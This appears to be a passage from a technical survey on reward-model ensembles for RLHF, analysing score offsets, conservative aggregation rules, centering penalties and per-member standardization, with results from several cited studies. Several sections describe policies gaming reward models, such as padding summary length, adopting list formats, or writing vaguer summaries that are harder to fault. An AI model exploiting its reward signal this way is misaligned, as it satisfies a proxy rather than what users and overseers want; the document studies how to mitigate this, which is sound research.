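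The researchers also counted how often the gold model preferred an ensemble's final response to one obtained with a single member. These are the percentages for members trained on noisy labels:

| Optimization | Member size | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7M | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n | 44M | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3B | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO | 7M | 50.8 | 59.0 |
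| PPO | 1.3B | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Offsets between members don't change how the mean ranks responses, so the mean's performance can't show that raw scores are comparable. The 75% gain in best-of-n is therefore weak evidence, since the mean already achieves most of it. The PPO results are stronger evidence because the variance penalty, apparently applied to raw scores, had a win rate about 7 to 8 percentage points higher than the mean's.

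The win rates also show that no single member set every minimum, at least in best-of-n with 44-million-parameter members and noisy labels. If one had, the minimum rule would have selected the same responses as that member alone and tied with it on every prompt. The rule's average win rate of 58.3% would then have required an average above 60% against the other four members, and a standard deviation across the five of at least 4 points. The reported standard deviation is 0.8. Different members also cannot have set all the minimums on different prompts, because the average win rate would then have been close to 50%, unless the pattern happened to favour the better member. One member's low zero point could still have partly distorted the rule by penalizing good responses.

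The results for different values of the coefficient $\lambda$ are another indirect sign that the offsets were modest. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well, and suggested that $\lambda$ may need no tuning. With large offsets, the members' weights under the variance rule would shift noticeably as $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, but performance barely changed. Performance could also have stayed steady because the gold score depended little on which members had the most weight.

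With noisy labels, the variance across members grew about 2.5-fold during training when PPO maximized the mean, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$. Fixed offsets contribute the same amount throughout, so this growth must come from how the members scored the new responses. Some of it may be due to unequal scales, which widen the gaps as scores rise. Still, it would have been hard for the variance to grow that much if it had consisted almost entirely of offsets.

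Together, these experiments make it likely that raw scores were good enough in this setup. But normalization might still have helped, since the experiments did not measure the offsets or include a normalized ensemble for comparison.

### Why identical training leaves zero points apart

Exchangeability describes the members before training. They can still end up with different offsets, just as five exchangeable dice can land on different numbers. The argument for raw scores works only if the offsets are close on each prompt after training, and nothing in the loss makes them close.

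The final scoring layer shows why. It usually computes $r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot z(x,y)$, where $z$ is the network's representation of the prompt and response and $w_i$ is a list of weights that starts at random values. For one preference pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -\Big(1 - \sigma\big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\,\big[z(x,y_w) - z(x,y_l)\big]$$

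Plain gradient descent therefore moves the weights only along differences between the representations of two responses to the same prompt. The component $\bar z(x)$ that all the responses to a prompt share cancels in the bracket. But the member's typical score on the prompt is about $w_i \cdot \bar z(x)$, and the part of that score that comes from outside the trained directions keeps its random starting value. If the layer has a constant term, that term receives no gradient.

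Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight make this less exact, weight decay slowly shrinks the random part, and full fine-tuning also changes $z$. None of these gives the members a common zero point. Starting every scoring layer from the same weights would remove this source of offsets, but it would also remove one of the two sources of variation between members in Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

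Unlike their offsets, the members' scales affect the loss. Coste and colleagues saw only minor variation in validation loss between members, which is some evidence that the scales were similar.

### Ten scoring layers on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same hyperparameters to measure how much their scores would differ. In their example, the ten models give widely varying scores to the same correct response to a prompt asking who created Superman. Different offsets alone could produce this spread.

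Their larger measurement helps separate offsets from disagreement about quality. On the four datasets of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, they computed two variances across ensemble members, one for the preferred response's score and one for the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. Offsets do not affect the second. The table gives the average variances for scores on a scale of 1 to 20.

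| Dataset | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference | Share common to both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

The shares follow from the paper's variances, though the paper does not state them. If scores vary as much for rejected responses as for preferred ones, the variance common to both responses is the variance of a single score minus half the variance of the difference between the two scores. By this estimate, 72% to 99% of the apparent disagreement is a shift in both responses' scores that preference training leaves undetermined.

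The effect on the minimum rule is clearest on Reasoning, where the shared shifts have a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the members' judgements of individual responses differ by only about 0.2. If the shifts are normally distributed, the lowest of five such members sits about 2.5 points below the average and about 1.4 points below the next lowest, so one member would set the minimum for nearly every response to a typical prompt. The objection that a minimum is meaningless without a shared zero point therefore fully applies to an ensemble like this, even though its members were trained alike.

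The argument from estimation error also fails here. The correction described above is noisiest when $n = 1$, which means subtracting a member's score for just one other response. The spread that remains is then the variance of the difference between the two scores, and it is smaller than the raw spread on all four datasets, by 44% on Chat and by 98% on Reasoning.

The remaining variance, too, is only partly real disagreement, though Banerjee and colleagues read it as a sign that members differ in their preferences. Members with the same preferences but unequal scales would also give different score differences, and the discrepancy would grow with the gap in quality. This could be why the variance is larger on Chat than on Chat-Hard, whose pairs are meant to be harder to tell apart. The averages also don't show whether a member's shift is the same on every prompt.

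It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to other ensembles, because the ten members shared one network. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model with a single scoring layer on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, added nine more scoring layers, and trained all ten layers for another half epoch. The members therefore use the same representations, which probably reduces their real disagreement and so raises the share due to offsets. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each member.

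Unequal training may also explain the variance. If the original scoring layer stayed in the ensemble, as the description implies, it had received three times as much training as the other nine. One member scoring 6.3 points away from nine that agree exactly is enough to produce a variance of 4. The variances alone can't show whether this happened, but a plot of each member's average score would. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, again report substantial disagreement between reward models trained independently on the same preferences.

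The 2024 paper also tried a variance penalty in PPO, using twenty scoring layers on a fully fine-tuned network with 1 billion parameters. Each run took its reward from one layer and subtracted 0.1 times the variance of the other nineteen layers' scores. Banerjee and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the trained policy did no better than its starting point, according to a gold reward model. The penalty made little difference for a 7-billion-parameter policy. As the permitted KL divergence grew from 0.5 to 8, the failure rate rose from 27.7% to 64.3% without the penalty and from 26.7% to 62.3% with it.

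When the researchers instead centred the reward and divided it by the same kind of variance estimate, failures fell to between 4.7% and 7.0%. The raw spread was apparently of some use, so offsets in the variance may not explain the penalty's poor result. The penalty also acted on one member's reward instead of the ensemble's mean, so that test is a poor replication of the earlier success with mean-minus-variance.

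Raw scores from similar members are thus a reasonable default only after someone has measured the offsets. Repeating Banerjee and colleagues' comparison takes little compute. It requires scoring two responses to each of a few hundred prompts with every member, then comparing the variance of the scores across members with the variance of their differences. If the differences vary about twice as much as the scores, offsets are negligible. If they vary much less, the members lack a shared zero point despite their shared training recipe.

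### Members trained on absolute labels

The case for raw scores is much stronger when members learn from labels on individual responses, such as whether a text is toxic or a claim is accurate. With a label $t$ of 1 or 0, the usual loss for one response is

$$-\,t\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) - (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)$$

The logistic loss for binary labels on individual responses depends on the score itself rather than a difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes the loss. Suppose a toxicity member gives a response a score of −2, which correctly predicts a 12% chance that an annotator calls it toxic. Adding 5 to the score raises the prediction to 95% and the expected loss from 0.37 to 2.69. Training would quickly undo such a shift. When the loss is minimized with respect to a global offset, the average predicted probability equals the share of positive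 labels, which is the same for every member trained on the same labels. Squared error on numerical ratings also determines the offset, because adding a constant $C$ to the predictions of a member that was right on average increases its expected loss by $C^2$.

Absolute labels fix each member's zero point only relative to its own labels. If one member learns from data in which 5% of texts are toxic and another from a rebalanced set in which half are, their scores for the same text will differ by about 2.9. Members trained on ratings from a strict group and a lenient group will also have different zero points because, as Banerjee and colleagues note, directly elicited scores vary with people's opinions and biases.

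Raw scores are also hard to compare when members predict different properties. A score of zero means even odds of toxicity for one member and even odds of accuracy for another, and those zeros need not be equally good, even after flipping the sign of the toxicity score so that higher is better. Taking a minimum over the two scores requires deciding how much toxicity is as bad as a given amount of inaccuracy, which label data can't determine. And if even one member of a mixed ensemble learned from pairwise preferences, its offset is arbitrary, so it can dominate the minimum however well the labels fix the other members' scores.

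## Fixing the zero point during reward-model training

If the preference loss leaves the offset undetermined, the direct remedy is to add something to the loss that determines it. Eisenstein and colleagues did this in 2023. To make medians and minimums across members meaningful, they added a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each training pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

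The coefficient $\eta$ was 0.01 in both of their preference tasks. Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign inside an objective that training maximizes, which would favour large sums if taken literally. Because their stated aim is to push the sums toward zero, the loss above uses the sign that does so.

### Sums and differences

The effect is easiest to see with the pair's sum and difference as variables. Let $s = r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)$ and $d = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$. The two scores are then $(s+d)/2$ and $(s-d)/2$, and the loss for the pair is

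$$-\log\sigma(d) + \eta\,s^2$$

The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. If the sum and difference can vary independently, the best sum is zero and the best difference $d$ is the same as without the second term. The scores are then $d/2$ and $-d/2$, with the zero point at the pair's midpoint. A member that scored two responses 3 and 1 and a member that scored them −97 and −99 would both end up with scores of 1 and −1. Any positive $\eta$ gives the same result.

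The size of $\eta$ does affect how hard training pulls. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}}{\partial r(x,y_w)} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) + 2\eta s, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}}{\partial r(x,y_l)} = \big(1-\sigma(d)\big) + 2\eta s$$

The preference term pushes the two scores apart, while the penalty moves both in the same direction by the same amount. With $\eta = 0.01$ and both scores 5 points too high, the penalty's gradient on each score has magnitude 0.20, compared with 0.12 from the preference term when the preferred response leads by 2. When the scores are only half a point too high, the penalty's gradient drops to 0.02. Large offsets should therefore disappear early, but small ones may well remain after a short training run.

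The penalty also updates the part of the network where offsets tend to start. For a scoring layer with weights $w$ and representations $z$, the penalty's gradient with respect to $w$ is $2\eta s\,[z(x,y_w)+z(x,y_l)]$. This gradient includes the component of $z$ that all responses to a prompt share. The preference loss alone leaves the weights on that component near their random starting values.

In the earlier example with three members, subtracting 5 from A's scores made every rule pick the exploit. Suppose the good and mediocre responses had been a training pair, and the penalty had moved the midpoint of each member's scores for that pair to zero.

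| Response | Scores from A, B, C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.40, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mediocre | −0.40, −0.45, −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Exploit | 3.40, −1.05, −0.95 | −1.05 |

The minimum rule and both mean-minus-spread rules pick the good response again. The exploit did not need to be in the training data, because A's offset is the same for every response to the prompt.

The penalty does not equalize the members' scales. If one member scores a pair of responses 2 and −2 and another scores it 0.5 and −0.5, both sums are zero, so neither is penalized. Because the penalty centers the training responses' scores on zero and optimization looks for responses that score higher, the minimum rule still relies on the member whose scores rise least.

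### What the penalty costs

Training can adjust the sum and difference of a pair's scores separately only if no response appears in more than one pair and the ensemble member can set every score independently. Suppose annotators compare each pair of three responses equally often, and their choice rates correspond to scores of 2, 0 and −2. The pairwise sums are then 2, 0 and −2, and no offset can make them all zero, so training can reduce the penalty further only by shrinking the scores. With $\eta = 0.01$, the full loss is lowest at scores of about 1.78, 0 and −1.78, which reduces the scale by 11%.

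A network that generalizes faces the same pressure even if each response appears once, because it cannot give a response one score next to a strong rival and another next to a weak one. If both responses to a prompt come independently from the same source, and a member's scores for that source's responses have mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$, the expected penalty is

$$\eta\,\big[\,4\,m(x)^2 + 2\,v(x)\,\big]$$

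The first part sets the zero at the average training response to the prompt, and the second part favours a smaller scale. The second part acts in the same way on all members trained on the same pairs, so most of the shrinkage should be common to them. Shared shrinkage amounts to a change of unit, which matters for $\lambda$ in the mean-minus-variance rule and for the KL coefficient.

This zero doesn't measure how good the responses to a prompt are, because the midpoint is zero whether both training responses are excellent or both are terrible. This doesn't matter for an ensemble, whose members only need to share a zero point for each prompt.

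Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested the same penalty on single reward models for prompts that combine images and text. By default, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and about 200,000 preference pairs. Performance generally declined across several metrics as they raised the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1, and they left the penalty out of their final model.

That is a reason to keep the coefficient small, but we can infer little about ensembles from it. Benchmarks of this kind check whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, and adding the same offset to both scores doesn't change which is higher. The test could therefore detect the penalty's drawbacks but not the benefit Eisenstein and colleagues wanted from it. Zhang and colleagues also built ensembles, but they combined the scores using plain and weighted averages, which don't need a common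 zero point.

### Ensembles trained with the penalty

Eisenstein and colleagues built their reward models on T5, an older Google language model, at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They formed two kinds of five-member ensemble. A *pretrain ensemble* contained models from five different pretraining runs, and a *fine-tune ensemble* contained five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network.

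The experiments covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing articles without adding unsupported claims. The ensemble members for the first two tasks were trained on human preferences with the penalty. Those for the third were trained without it, because they used labels on individual texts, which already fix the zero point.

The main evaluator was a larger T5 reward model with 79.5% validation accuracy on Reddit summaries. The second evaluator, PaLM 2, compared each policy's response with one from the policy before alignment. It compared them eight times in each order, and the majority verdict determined which response won.

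Pretraining seeds mattered more than fine-tuning seeds. When the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. Going from a single sample to the best of 64 raised the score by 2.21 points under the model that made the selection, 1.96 under other models from the same run, and 1.68 under models from other runs. Offsets cancel in both comparisons, so these differences reflect disagreements about quality.

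The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat the unaligned policy's response, according to the larger T5 evaluator. The policy generated 64 candidates per prompt for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Rule | Summaries, 220M, pretrain | Summaries, 3B, pretrain | Summaries, 3B, fine-tune | Dialogue, 3B, pretrain | Dialogue, 3B, fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
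| Mean minus SD | 73.1 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Single model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

The mean did best with the largest ensemble members. Conservative rules led only on summarization with smaller members, by a point or less. The paper suggests that high variance may be a bigger problem there. In dialogue, the mean led at every size for both kinds of ensemble.

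Most of the benefit of ensembling therefore appeared under a rule that doesn't need the penalty. The minimum rule's results are more informative about zero points. If one member had set every minimum, the rule's win rate would probably have been close to the single-model average of 85.3%. It was 88.3% with the pretrain ensemble, and the gap was wider at the smaller sizes (84.1% against 79.2% with 770 million parameters), so several members must have set minimums. We would expect this if the penalty worked, but the members' zero points could also have been close without it.

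The dialogue results are less reassuring. With the smallest members, the minimum over a fine-tune ensemble won 72.5% of comparisons, slightly less than a single model's 72.7%, while the mean won 74.1%. Offsets that remained after training could explain this, but the minimum could also be rejecting good responses whenever one member scores them too low.

A run without the penalty would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report how far apart the members' zero points were after training. The study is good evidence that members trained with the penalty can form useful ensembles, but it doesn't show that the penalty made those ensembles better.

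The reinforcement-learning experiments included the mean, the median and the mean-minus-SD rule, but not the minimum. Again, no rule was consistently best. In dialogue with the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble and the weakest KL penalty, the evaluator's average score was 2.69 for mean minus SD, 2.65 for the mean and 2.25 for a single model. With the 220-million-parameter members and the weakest KL penalty tried at that size, the average score was 1.22 for the mean, 0.64 for mean minus SD and −0.35 for a single model.

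No aggregation rule could have prevented some failures, such as the rise in list-format answers. In Reddit summarization, training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and a measure of how much text they copied from the post. In the third task, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that claims less is harder to fault. Every member gave these changes higher scores. In the third task, labels fixed the members' zero points, so their scores were comparable in the sense that the minimum rule requires, but the ensemble still failed to penalize the exploit.

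### One zero for the whole batch

A later method moves the zero point from the pair to the training batch. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, call it batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the added loss is

$$\lambda_{\text{B}}\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\big[r(x_j,y_{w,j})+r(x_j,y_{l,j})\big]\Big)^2$$

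which is the squared average of all $2B$ scores. (The paper writes the coefficient as $\lambda$, but it has no connection with the $\lambda$ of the variance rule.)

For an ensemble, this is a much weaker constraint than the per-pair penalty. Let $\mu$ be the average midpoint over all prompts and $V$ the variance of midpoints between prompts. The expected penalties are

$$\text{per pair: } 4\eta\,(\mu^2 + V), \qquad \text{per batch: } \lambda_{\text{B}}\Big(\mu^2 + \frac{V}{B}\Big)$$

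Both penalties remove a global offset, but the batch penalty has little effect on variation between prompts because high and low midpoints cancel within the batch. With the settings from Hong and colleagues' main comparison, $\lambda_{\text{B}} = 0.001$ and $B = 128$, the weight on $V$ is about 0.000008, compared with 0.04 for the per-pair penalty with $\eta = 0.01$.

Suppose a member's scores are 5 points too high on half the prompts and 5 points too low on the other half. Under the minimum rule, this member would tend to set the ensemble's score on the prompts where it scores too low and have no effect on the rest. The batch penalty adds only about 0.0002 to the loss on average, so it does almost nothing to correct these offsets. The per-pair penalty would add 1.0 to the loss on every pair.

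Hong and colleagues designed the method to help single reward models generalize better to unfamiliar prompts and responses, not for use with ensembles. A reward model's score is the product of the length of its scoring-weight vector, the length of the network's final hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the weight vector's length stayed near 1 during training, while the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew and became more variable. They attribute poor generalization to this growing spread in hidden-state lengths. With the batch penalty, the lengths varied less and stayed in a similar range on unfamiliar data.

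Their explanation for the improvement does not quite match the loss they print. They argue that the penalty restrains extreme scores because its gradient for each response is proportional to that response's score. But the printed loss penalizes the squared batch average, whose gradient is proportional to that average and is the same for every response. Scores of 10 and −10 in the same batch cancel, so that pair of outliers incurs no penalty. The gradient they give is for a penalty on the average *squared* score, which would restrain outliers and also shrink the scale. If the code follows that gradient instead of the printed loss, the experiments tested a different method from the one described.

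Results for single reward models are promising. Hong and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs labelled by a gold reward model. The regularized models agreed best with the gold model in all four tests, which paired familiar or unfamiliar prompts with responses from familiar or unfamiliar language models. In reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the gold score kept rising under the regularized reward model but stalled in the second half of training under the ordinary one.

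With 8-billion-parameter models, raising the penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, a test of reward-model accuracy, from 47.8% to 55.7%. It reduced accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A policy trained against the regularized model (with a coefficient of 0.001) had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of assistants, compared with 8.4% with the ordinary model, and its responses were about 39% shorter. The ordinary model was another team's published checkpoint, so other training differences may have contributed.

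The same paper includes a loss that incidentally fixes a zero point. It adds $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)) - \log\sigma(-r(x,y_l))$ to the preference loss, which rewards positive scores for winners and negative ones for losers. For an isolated pair, symmetry again puts the midpoint of the two scores at zero. But the extra terms also stretch the scale. If people prefer one response 88% of the time, the ordinary loss is lowest when that response leads by 2, while the combined loss is lowest when it leads by about 2.9. Hong and colleagues found this loss consistently less accurate than the ordinary one. The squared-sum penalty seems a better way to set the same zero point.

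TRL, the open-source library that Hong and colleagues adapted for their training, can add the per-pair squared-sum penalty through its `center_rewards_coefficient` option. In TRL's 2025 releases, this option was off by default. Ensemble members trained with those defaults have arbitrary offsets, so the training configuration is worth checking before taking a minimum over them.

### Where the learned zero may not hold

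The penalty gives members a common zero only if they are trained on the same pairs. Suppose two members are trained on different pairs for the same prompt. On a common scale, the first member's pair has qualities of 3 and 1, and the second's has qualities of 1 and −1. If the penalty sets each member's zero at the midpoint of its own pair, the zeros will be at 2 and 0. The first member's scores for that prompt will then be 2 points lower than the second's, so the penalty will have created the kind of offset it was meant to remove.

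Giving members different random samples of one dataset should do less damage, because a network learns its zero point partly from similar prompts and much of the difference averages out. This averaging doesn't help when members train on different datasets. If one dataset pairs responses from a strong language model and another pairs responses from a weak one, a response to nearly any prompt will have to be better to score zero under the first member. Ensembles whose members all train on the same data, like those of Coste and colleagues, avoid this problem.

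The penalty acts only on training pairs, so a member's zero point on any other prompt is an extrapolation. Members trained on the same data will probably extrapolate alike, but neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues measured whether they do. Held-out pairs would be enough to check this, by comparing the variance across members of the midpoint $s/2$ with that of the half-difference $d/2$ for each pair. If members' errors on the two responses are independent and equally large, disagreement about quality contributes equally to both variances, so any excess in the midpoint variance comes from offsets that the penalty did not remove.

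The policy's own responses can also score far from the zero point. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, single samples from the unaligned policy averaged 0.67 in summarization and 0.59 in dialogue with the largest ensemble members, if the reported averages are raw scores. Selecting the best of 64 summaries raised the summarization average to 2.88.

A true offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so distance alone does not bring one back. But as policy training proceeds, the responses become more alike, and a disagreement among members about a feature that all the responses share has the same effect as an offset. Suppose the policy learns to answer every question with a list, and member A scores lists 3 points lower than the other members. While the policy writes both lists and ordinary prose, A's low scores are useful information. Once every candidate is a list, A scores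 them all 3 points below the others and sets nearly every minimum. The choice between one list and another then depends on A alone, even though every member keeps the zero point it learned in reward-model training.

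## Standardizing each member's scores after training

Another way to give members a common zero point and unit is to take each member's scores after training, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation. This requires no change to reward-model training and works even for members that different teams trained on different data. The argument for it is that if all the members estimate the same reward, perfect members would have the same mean and standard deviation on any set of responses, so any difference in these two numbers must come from offsets, scales or errors of judgement. Standardizing removes all of these differences, including those caused by errors, which an ensemble is supposed to reveal.

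### Three sources for the mean and standard deviation

The standardized score of member $i$ is

$$\tilde R_i(x,y) = \frac{R_i(x,y) - m_i}{s_i}$$

where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the member's scores on some set of responses. A *fixed set*, such as a thousand held-out prompts with a response to each, gives every member one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training run. The *current batch* gives new values at each training step, computed over the responses to all the prompts in that step. A *group*, meaning the several responses that the policy samples for one prompt, gives separate values for every prompt.

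With scores of the form $R_i = b_i u_i + C_i(x)$, subtracting a mean taken over many prompts leaves

$$R_i(x,y) - m_i = b_i\big[u_i(x,y) - \bar u_i\big] + \big[C_i(x) - \bar C_i\big]$$

where the bars mark averages over the set. The last bracket is zero only if the offset is the same for every prompt. A group mean leaves no such remainder, because the same $C_i(x)$ enters every score in the group:

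$$R_i(x,y) - m_i(x) = b_i\big[u_i(x,y) - \bar u_i(x)\big]$$

| Source of the statistics | Global offset | Per-prompt offset | Changes during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Removed | Remains | No |
| Current batch | Removed | Remains | At every step |
| Responses to one prompt | Removed | Removed | At every step, separately for each prompt |

Per-prompt offsets also distort the standard deviation when it comes from many prompts. If offsets and quality vary independently,

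$$s_i^2 = b_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u_i) + \mathrm{Var}(C_i)$$

with variances taken over the set. Suppose two members have a scale of 1 and their $u_i$ have a variance of 1, but the second member's offset varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. The first member's scores are divided by 1 and the second's by 2.24. Standardizing has then shrunk the second member's score differences to 45% of the first's, although the scales were equal to begin with. Centring each prompt's scores before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

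Group statistics are also noisy because a group usually contains only a few responses. For normally distributed scores, a standard deviation estimated from 4 responses has a relative error of about 40%, and one estimated from 16 has an error of about 18%. All members score the same responses, so they share some of this error, and only the part they don't share is harmful. For example, if a group happens to contain unusually good answers, every member's mean rises and comparisons between members hardly change.

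### Where the practice comes from

Standardizing ensemble members predates RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They fitted several reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and obtained the reward by "independently normalizing each of these predictors and then averaging the results". They also normalized the rewards that the policy received to zero mean and constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine where the rewards are centered. Their method section doesn't specify which data they used to compute the normalization statistics.

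This is a precedent for standardizing members, but not for taking a minimum over them. Averaging also depends less on normalization than taking a minimum does. The clips in a pair generally began from different states of the game or robot, so a predictor that gave too much reward in some states would get comparisons wrong. The only error that could go unnoticed was a constant added to the reward at every step, because the clips were equally long, and subtracting a single mean removes that constant. Preference data for language models doesn't compare responses to different prompts, so the same procedure leaves per-prompt offsets in place.

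A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), specifies the data used for normalization. Every 100,000 agent steps, the training procedure normalized the outputs of its single reward model to zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the stored clips that annotators had compared. The researchers chose 0.05 by experiment and warned that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

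*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained image generators on three rewards, each standardized separately with batch statistics and then added with equal weights. One reward came from a Bradley-Terry model trained on about 5 million votes, and the other two from checklists of what an image should and should not contain. One of the trained models gained 69 Elo points on a public leaderboard, but this gain reflects the whole training method, not the standardization alone.

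The team added detectors for known exploits rather than relying on standardizing to prevent them. A detection cancelled any positive preference reward for that image. After standardizing, "positive" only means above the batch average. If every image in a batch exploits the preference model, cancelling positive rewards lowers the above-average images to the average, but images that exploit the model less than average still score below it. The policy can therefore still gain by exploiting the preference model a little more.

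### Standardizing within each prompt

Methods that sample several responses per prompt can get group statistics with almost no extra computation. GDPO, by Liu and colleagues, uses them to normalize each reward before summing, then standardizes the sums over the whole batch. This last step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and training occasionally failed to converge without it.

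*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie et al., 2026) applied the same normalization when training an image generator on a Bradley-Terry preference reward and a checklist reward for following the prompt. Training on the preference reward alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training on the checklist reward alone lowered the preference score by 2.5%. Training on both raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. Both methods add their rewards, so an offset in any reward doesn't change how responses to the same prompt compare. Any benefit from normalization must therefore have come from dividing by the standard deviation.

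*DARC* is closer to a conservative ensemble, since it combines reward models that are all meant to predict general preferences. For each prompt, it pools each reward model's scores for all the candidate responses and slightly reworded versions of them, then standardizes the scores with that pool's mean and standard deviation. It then summarizes the scores of each response's versions cautiously and combines the reward models with a soft minimum, the same kind of formula that Hahami and colleagues derived from an adversary. A reward model's offset does not affect how much its score changes when a response is reworded. Normalization is necessary only when the method compares one reward model with another.

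*DARC* tested this on 500 prompts with three public reward models of different designs. Compared with selection by average score, the basic version chose a response with a higher combined score on 278 prompts, a lower one on 49, and an equal one on 173. But the same reward models both selected and scored the responses, so the result is weak evidence that the responses were better. The comparison also did not include the soft minimum without normalization.

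### A soft minimum over standardized scores

The most detailed experiments with conservative rules on standardized scores come from Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*. Their concern was that a sum of rewards allows a high score on one criterion to hide a failure on another. They standardize each of $M$ reward channels within the group, as GDPO does, and then combine the standardized scores $Z_j$ into

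$$A = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\kappa Z_j}\Big)$$

This is the same soft minimum as before, with $\kappa$ (written $k$ in the paper) in place of Hahami and colleagues' $1/\tau$. It approaches the mean when $\kappa$ is small and the minimum when $\kappa$ is large. In between, channels with lower standardized scores get more weight, but the others still get some.

In the main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria, and a language model judged whether a response met each one. The policy generated 16 responses per prompt, and $\kappa$ rose from 0.5 to 2.0 over 300 training steps. The researchers chose this schedule based on single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the other sizes.

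They trained five seeds of every method and tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring rubrics. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation across seeds for the best and last checkpoints of each run. The "raw sum" method adds the weighted criteria before normalizing, and the other four standardize each criterion first.

| Size and checkpoint | Raw sum | Mean | Soft minimum | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
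|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, best | 0.179 ± 0.007 | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.005 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.172 ± 0.009 |
| 3B, last | 0.064 ± 0.043 | 0.111 ± 0.036 | 0.154 ± 0.020 | 0.136 ± 0.012 | 0.023 ± 0.025 |
| 7B, best | 0.213 ± 0.011 | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.214 ± 0.010 | 0.190 ± 0.013 | 0.215 ± 0.007 |
| 7B, last | 0.035 ± 0.044 | 0.022 ± 0.026 | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.041 ± 0.070 | 0.160 ± 0.035 |
| 14B, best | 0.232 ± 0.006 | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.222 ± 0.018 |
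| 14B, last | 0.039 ± 0.078 | 0.042 ± 0.084 | 0.217 ± 0.044 | 0.157 ± 0.077 | 0.153 ± 0.080 |

The soft minimum helped most late in training. At 14 billion parameters, the mean's score fell from 0.207 to 0.042, while the soft minimum's fell only from 0.254 to 0.217. The plain minimum was competitive at 3 and 14 billion parameters but lost most of its gains at 7 billion. The variance penalty did well at 7 billion, where the researchers had tuned its coefficient, but had the worst final score at 3 billion.

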